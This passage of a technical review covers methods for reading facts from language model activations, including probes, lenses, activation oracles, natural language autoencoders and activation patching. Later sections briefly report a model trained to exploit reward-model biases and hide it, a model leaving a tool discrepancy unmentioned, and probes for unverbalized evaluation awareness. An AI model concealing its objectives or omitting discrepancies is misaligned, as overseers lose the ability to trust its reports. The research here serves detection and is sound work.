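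$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h} \sum_j \mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\, V_h(j)$$

$V_h(j)$ is the information the head takes from position $j$, $\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)$ is the weight it gives to that position, and $W_{O,h}$ maps the result into the residual stream. The probe could therefore use each head's contribution separately.

Linear probes on these contributions identified the correct relation out of five 89.7 to 91.1 per cent of the time, after training on five examples of each. Probes on the combined attention output scored 75.1 to 86.8 per cent. Accuracy fell to about 65 per cent when the probes used only what each head took from the last token of the first name, which suggests that much of the useful signal came from elsewhere in the text.

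In a harder test with 16 relations, scores varied widely between relations. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was between 66.8 and 72.1 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, "constellation" scored 99 per cent, whereas "part of" scored 40 and "spouse" 41. Relations with many possible objects tended to score lower. Wikidata lists 88 different objects for "constellation" and more than half a million for "part of". There were exceptions, such as "follows", which has twice as many objects as "spouse" but scored 70 per cent. Relations also scored lower when the same two entities tend to be linked in several ways, as family members are, and when the probe's signal was spread over many heads.

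Popovič and Färber considered whether the probes were just picking up telltale words. Only 5 to 8 per cent of the probes' errors strongly fitted that explanation. However, the models were given the whole sentence except the names, and in one example "mother of" came directly before the blank. A probe that recognises "mother" here shows that attention has carried the relation to the right place, but gives little evidence about whether the weights store who the mother is. Popovič and Färber also caution that their head scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

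### Facts that models encode but do not state

Decoding is most interesting when its result differs from the model's output. To produce such cases, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer for 2 per cent of the 11,891 prompts. They also applied the relation map to the vector at the last mention of the subject, which is England in this example. The map ranked the true answer first for 54 per cent of the prompts, so the model had often computed the fact even though it repeated the falsehood.

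Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models fail to state even without such bait. They define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

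Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and they added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe that used the activations for a question and a proposed answer to predict whether the answer was correct. They trained the probe on different questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

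The probe ranked answers better than any of the three external scores, for every model and every relation. Its advantage averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, it ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

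The example also shows how a probe could get this result without reading a hidden fact. Product names often contain the manufacturer's name, so a probe that learned to prefer answers sharing a word with the question would rank the same two answers highest. But Gekhman and colleagues chose relations that are hard to guess, and this shortcut would help little with spouses or authors. The overall result is good evidence that the activations contain information that doesn't appear in the usual outputs, but weaker evidence about any single fact.

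Whether knowledge counts as "hidden" also depends on which ways of asking were tried. In every setting, asking the model whether a proposed answer was true revealed more knowledge than measuring the probability that it would generate that answer. This accounts for much of Llama's small gap. Some knowledge that looks hidden can therefore be accessed through the model's output if the question supplies the answer.

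### Recognising a fact before producing it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) controlled what models learned in order to study the gap between producing a fact and recognising it. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could supply the answer and whether they could judge proposed answers as right or wrong.

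All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. At some stages they verified facts well above chance but produced almost none. This gap usually closed with enough training, though it persisted throughout in one of the small models. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

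The same pattern appears in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026, gave the correct final score half the time. When someone proposed a score, it accepted correct ones 80 per cent of the time and rejected wrong ones 88 per cent of the time. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how well it recalled scores or judged proposed ones.

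These percentages are not directly comparable, since random guessing would verify half the claims correctly but would almost never produce the right basketball score. Verifying also requires less information, since a yes-or-no judgement takes at most one bit. A weak association in the weights could be enough for the model to recognise an answer, but not enough for it to produce that answer over more strongly associated ones. Much hidden knowledge may consist of such weak associations, rather than complete facts that something prevents the model from saying.

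The difference matters when editing a fact in a model. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on sentences with a new answer, the models switched to producing that answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Checking only which answer the models produced would have missed this.

### Removing what a probe can read

A probe can read information that a model never uses. To test whether a model used a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed the property from the activations and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label.

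They applied the method to BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before they deleted any directions, its accuracy was 94 per cent, because in this test BERT could see the word it had to predict. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
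|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much performance fell when the property was removed. The result for grammatical dependency is not very informative, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random also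 left the model nearly useless.

Information that is useless for one task may still matter for another. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point. An earlier layer may also have already used the information, in which case deleting it from the last layer is too late to affect the prediction.

None of these properties is a fact about the world, and a fact would be harder to remove cleanly. Deleting Merkel's mother tongue from the vector at "kel" would probably also delete much of her nationality, since the two usually go together. A deletion can also remove too little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "Is Not a Necessity Test", and a new probe trained after such a deletion may well find the property again. Elazar and colleagues' repeated deletions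 deal with this for linear probes, but a later layer could still use a nonlinear trace that those probes can't detect.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the model uses the directions that their relation maps identify. They ran the maps backwards to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for GPT-J to output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument, and then made that change during a run. Such edits usually succeeded for relations with faithful maps, and for almost every relation they succeeded more often than the map matched the model's answers. The later layers evidently respond to these directions. But the model may not rely on them in ordinary runs, because a calculated edit can push a vector somewhere that no ordinary prompt would take it. A more natural test is to swap in an activation that the model produced in another run.

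## Translating activations into words

A probe or relation map covers only the property or relation it was built for, such as a person's mother tongue. Other methods turn an activation into words without requiring a researcher to choose the fact in advance. The simplest ranks the tokens in the vocabulary with a single matrix multiplication. The most ambitious uses one language model to describe the activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Longer descriptions are easier to understand, but they can also include more invented details.

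### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding early, to the residual stream vector $h_\ell$ after some layer $\ell$ before the last:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before it. The method, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed in 2020, requires no training. Applying it to the vector at "is" in the Merkel prompt could show the layer at which "German" starts to outrank the other tokens.

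The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents "German" along the same direction as the last layer, which is often untrue. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the known consequences: the lens is unreliable in early layers, is biased toward some tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens is meant to correct the mismatch with a map for each layer, which researchers train to reproduce the model's final prediction. This makes it good at predicting the output, but it tends to miss the intermediate concepts the model computes.

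### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, uses the model itself to translate activations into words. A researcher saves an activation from one run and inserts it into a second run, in place of a word in a prompt that asks for a description. If the activation came from "kel" and the prompt was "Tell me about X", the model might continue as though X were Merkel.

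The answer can be a whole sentence instead of a list of tokens, but it is hard to tell where a fact in it came from. The saved vector may contain only Merkel's identity. The model could then retrieve her mother tongue from its weights during the second run, just as it would if the prompt had used her name.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a lens that corrects for what later layers usually do to an activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues, it averages Jacobians, but over a thousand samples of general text instead of a few examples of one relation:

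$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{s,\;u \ge s}\; \frac{\partial\, h_L(u)}{\partial\, h_\ell(s)}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the position of the activation, $u$ is the same position or any later one, and $h_L$ is the vector after the last layer. The mean covers all such pairs in all the samples. A token therefore ranks highly if the activation tends to make the model output it at some point, not necessarily next. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged.

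In a two-dimensional example, suppose a middle layer represents "German" as $(1, 0)$, but the unembedding looks for it along $(0, 1)$. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "German" a score of 0. If later layers usually turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, then

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

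and the J-lens gives "German" a score of 1.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to infer a concept it never outputs. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six, and the tuned lens did worst. One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to infer that the subject was Mars before answering "red". The J-lens's top-ranked word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in later layers but fragments such as "vah" in earlier ones. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model.

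The J-lens has three main limits for reading facts. It can name only concepts that have a single-token name, so a surname that the tokenizer splits may not appear. It also does not show how concepts are related, so its output can list both "France" and "Paris" without indicating that Paris is the capital of France. Finally, its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the most informative range in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth.

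### Swapping France for China

Each token has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to replace one concept with another during a run. To replace France with China, they put the two countries' vectors into the columns of a matrix $V$ and calculated how much of each the activation contained:

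$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. If the activation contained 5 units of France and 1 of China, it now contains 1 of France and 5 of China. The part of the activation outside these two directions stays the same.

They made this swap at every token position across a band of middle layers, using prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". The model output China's capital, language and continent, retrieving these answers without being given them.

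A larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind of item. The answer that fitted the new item became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the strength of the swap was doubled. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the swap. The model may handle small numbers differently, or represent them along directions that don't match the number words.

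The swap changes which country the model looks up and leaves its stored facts about both countries unchanged. When it works, it is good evidence that several kinds of factual recall use the same representation of the subject. However, the vector for China might already contain some of "Beijing", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar objection with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where replacing spider with ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of the unspoken concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. If the spider vector had worked by containing the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

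### Recall without the verbalizable part

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space component of an activation as the part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. They asked the model to think of an item and name it, then swapped parts of the item's representation for those of another item. Swapping only the J-space component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5 per cent.

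Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to say next. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, hardly changed even with the widest band, but accuracy on questions that chain two facts fell to almost zero. They count one-step factual recall among the tasks the model can perform without the J-space.

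Their results support this more clearly for choosing a fact from a list than for producing one. On TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer, the same procedure reduced Sonnet 4.5's score to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Davidson and colleagues found a gap between recognising a fact and producing it, which may explain this result. What remains of the activation may be enough to pick out the right option but not to generate it.

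The J-lens can also list a concept that the model isn't using for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and replaced Spanish with French in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had listed "Spanish" about equally often for both tasks.

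### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. A prompt to the oracle contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after an early layer, they add a saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own residual stream vector $h$:

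$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. Without further training, this would be a form of Patchscopes. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples to train the oracle on three kinds of task. It had to answer questions about instructions in the studied model's prompt, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and supply the words just before or after the saved activations.

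One problem is text inversion, where an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text alone (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). For well-known facts, the oracle may need to recover only the subject's name. If it recognises Merkel in an activation, it can give her mother tongue from its own weights, because it started as a copy of a model that stores the fact.

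Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented facts. They made up 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a favourite board game, and trained copies of the studied models on 500 texts about each person. They gave these copies the prompt "My name is" followed by one of the names, and passed the activations to an oracle built from the original model. The oracle had not been trained on the texts, so its own weights did not contain the answers.

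The oracles for the open models gave the right attribute about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 per cent. The trained open copies could answer more than 80 per cent of such questions themselves. The oracles therefore recovered some facts that were stored only in the studied models' weights, but missed most of them. The activations may partly explain the misses, since linear probes reached only 25 per cent accuracy on a related dataset. The model may also not retrieve a person's favourite food when the prompt gives only their name.

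It is hard to tell from an oracle's answer whether the oracle is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and found that it often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers from released oracles were too generic to check. The order of the options in a question can also bias the answer. To correct for this, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses both orders when asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment".

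### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can guess its answer from the question it is asked. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describe an activation without being asked a specific question. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, and here the compressed form is a text of under 500 tokens.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the system from two modules. The activation verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation $z$. The activation reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the explanation without seeing the activation, and a final linear map turns its last vector into an estimate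 of $h$. Training minimises the average squared error of that estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\,\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of the squared error from guessing the average.

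Untrained copies don't work because the verbalizer, which has never received a middle-layer activation as a token, writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation at each text's last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce this description, in effect a summary of the text, from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

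After the warm start, both modules train together. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations. The fraction of variance explained rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later checked whether explanations in readable English contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French worsened reconstruction only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on their meaning. The explanations could still be false, because a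 reconstructor can also use the meaning of a false statement.

### From rabbit to mouse

The reconstructor also lets researchers intervene on a model by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They then converted the original and edited explanations into activations and added the difference, scaled up or down, to the model's activation at the line break.

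When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect in Opus 4.6. The explanation therefore captured something that influences the rhyme, but it was not a complete and exact description of the model's plan.

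Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention may simply have made that word more likely. To address this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave more odd numbers than when they added a random vector. This edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it is better evidence that the explanation had captured a reason for the model's choice. The model's original behaviour is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

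### Invented explanations

The main objection to these explanations is that the verbalizer may invent them. Like any language model, it can write fluent, specific text about something it has little information on. This is called confabulation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial amount of it.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted checkable claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and compared them with Opus's input text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or details. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. This pattern is a particular problem for reading facts, because the object of a fact is usually a specific detail. An explanation could correctly associate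 Merkel with German politics and still get her birthplace wrong.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims reliably.

Independent researchers tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. Using Anthropic's published code, they trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one autoencoder's warm start, they had Claude write false statements about each text instead of sensible summaries. After the warm start, this autoencoder explained 33 per cent of the variance, against 61 per cent for a normally trained one. By the end of training, it had almost caught up, with 68 per cent against 70. But Claude Opus 4.8 still judged 99.3 per cent of its statements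 to be false as descriptions of the text.

The normally trained autoencoder was not much better, with only 7.6 per cent of its statements plausible, down from 21 per cent after the warm start. One likely reason is that most of the reconstruction depends on a small part of the explanation. Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, explained 67 per cent of the variance.

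The same researchers found that training does remove some unwanted content. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary, and the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping reconstruction. A false statement that varies with the text can help reconstruction, so training is less likely to remove it.

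These results come from one small model and a reduced training set, and the false-claim rate is probably lower in larger models. For Opus 4.6, the same researchers reported that 64 per cent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. But the Opus autoencoder explained only 61 per cent of the variance, less than either Qwen autoencoder. A high reconstruction score is therefore not a reason to believe an explanation.

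### Checking an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes rather than trusting individual claims, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs across adjacent tokens. When they compared explanations at the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful but limited evidence, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and the verbalizer could make the same mistake about each of them. The analysis also covered only claims about the text. Claims about what the model knows or intends are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with.

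Their other reply is to confirm explanations by independent means. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the influence of internal features on the output and found that the model had computed 491 early and relied on it more than on the tool's result. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages. The explanations showed that it had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated replies. These cases show that explanations can lead to real discoveries, but they do not show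 how often explanations mislead.

Another test shows how hard it is to tell where a fact in an explanation came from. An earlier project had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. It had also trained the model to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for this model on general text that did not mention the study, and some of its explanations still named the study. But they had built the verbalizer from the same model, so its weights also contained the fact, and the name could have come from either the verbalizer or the activation.

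The J-lens has no such store of facts. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model from the same project, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of replies, even to unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to a version of the model without the hidden objective. The two words give much less information than a description of the study would, but they are better evidence that the activations themselves contained the topic.

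## Tracing recall by changing activations

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run and measures how the output changes. If a lens shows that the vector at "kel" contains "German", patching can test whether the model's answer depends on that vector.

### Three runs of one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching for facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation. In the damaged run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Angela Merkel", which obscures whom the prompt is about and lowers the probability of "German". In the third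 run, the researcher adds the same noise but restores one saved vector, for example the one at "kel" after layer 15, and the model computes everything that depends on it.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the damaged run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ its probability when the vector $h$ is restored. Then

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

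The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the answer's probability, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring the vector raises it again. If "German" has a probability of 60 per cent in the clean run, 10 per cent in the damaged run and 35 per cent after the restoration, the total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. Repeating the last run for every layer and token position shows where restoring a vector raises the probability.

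### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27 per cent in the clean runs, and the noise lowered it by 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector helped most at the last token of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising, since the model's prediction is computed from that position. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 regained 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

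To separate the effects of MLP layers and attention, they restored only what each had added to the residual stream. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

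A further test restored a vector at the subject while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their damaged values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention to its damaged values did not cause a similar loss. Producing the answer therefore depends on how the middle MLP layers change the subject's vector. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also suggested that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

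GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX gave similar maps, although attention in the first layers had a more visible role at the last subject token. Individual facts could differ from the average. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last token, "Player". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a particular woman. Saynova and colleagues' warning that averages mix recall with guesswork applies here too.

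### Noise and unnatural states

Embeddings with added noise don't correspond to any word, so the damaged run may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. The alternative is to swap in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they restored MLP layers at the last subject token, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while the peak with swapped subjects barely stood out. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together.

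Zhang and Nanda found signs of unnatural behaviour under noise in a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. One attention head that normally helps appeared to hurt performance under noise, because the noise had disrupted what it attended to. They do not conclude that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise.

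Part of the gap may arise because the two methods remove different information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between two prompts. If Bill Gates replaces Merkel, both prompts still concern a famous person's mother tongue, so patching won't find components that represent only this shared information. Noise removes all the information about the subject, so restoring a vector could recover some probability just by indicating that the subject is a person with a German-sounding name.

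Patching only part of an activation can create unnatural states even without noise. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can produce an illusion. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for France and −1 for China, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary prompts, but later layers would respond to it if it changed. A researcher patches the China run, $(-1, 0)$, with the France run, $(1, 0)$, but only along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

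$$(-1, 0) + \bigl(v\cdot(1,0) - v\cdot(-1,0)\bigr)\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the output changes, even though the model never uses that number to represent countries. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the model represents the country along $v$. Causal tracing avoids this problem because it restores whole vectors, but researchers who swap along chosen directions, as in the J-lens swaps of France for China, need to rule it out.

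### Sufficient or necessary

Restoring a vector in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while damaging a vector in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the two tests can disagree. If the answer needs the outputs of both component A and component B, restoring only one in a damaged run does nothing because the other is still damaged. Causal tracing would therefore miss both, although damaging either one in a clean run would break the answer. If either component is enough on its own, restoring either one brings the answer back, but damaging only one has no effect, so the damage test misses both.

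In real transformers, some heads in late layers depend on heads in early layers, and some heads do the same job as others. A low score in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component tested.

### Blocking attention

Geva and colleagues used a method called attention knockout to test which connections between positions are necessary for recall. Setting the attention score between two positions to minus infinity makes the attention weight zero, so nothing can pass directly between them in that layer. They blocked each connection in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information might otherwise cross in the next layer.

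In the middle and upper layers, stopping the last position from attending to the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. This order matches two of the three stages in the paper's account of recall, in which the relation reaches the end of the prompt and attention then extracts the answer from the subject.

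The remaining stage, before extraction, enriches the subject's vector. This enrichment can be measured by applying the logit lens at the last subject token and counting how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In later layers, nearly half did. Setting the outputs of early MLP layers to zero at that position reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. The answer was seldom prominent in the enriched vector. Its average rank there was about 1,000th when attention extracted it, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

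Blocking a connection between two positions can underestimate how much the answer depends on it, because information can cross between them before the blocked layers. The roles of attention and MLP layers may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention contributes more to recall at the last subject token than MLP layers do. Attention there also has to combine the pieces of the name, so this result alone does not show that the attention weights store the facts.

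### When other components make up for the damage

Another difficulty with knockout experiments is that they can understate a layer's contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's output changed and made up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost effect, so a layer that contributes 10 units to an answer's score might appear to contribute only 3.

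Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour across several model families when they removed single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it: removing a component changes how the model scales the rest of its final vector, and a few neurons stop suppressing information that they would normally erase.

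*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation in general works like those neurons. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of "German", and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 7, for a net contribution of 3. If the head is deleted, the score falls by only 3, because the neuron no longer subtracts 7. This looks as if the neuron had added 7 to make up for the loss. On this account, no dormant backup switches on when a component is deleted. On either account, deleting one component at a time gives a poor estimate of how much that component contributes.

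### The layers that one fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal set of layers that can turn a subject's name into a vector from which the model can answer a prompt, such as one about Merkel's mother tongue. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Each model answered all its prompts correctly, and every answer was a single token.

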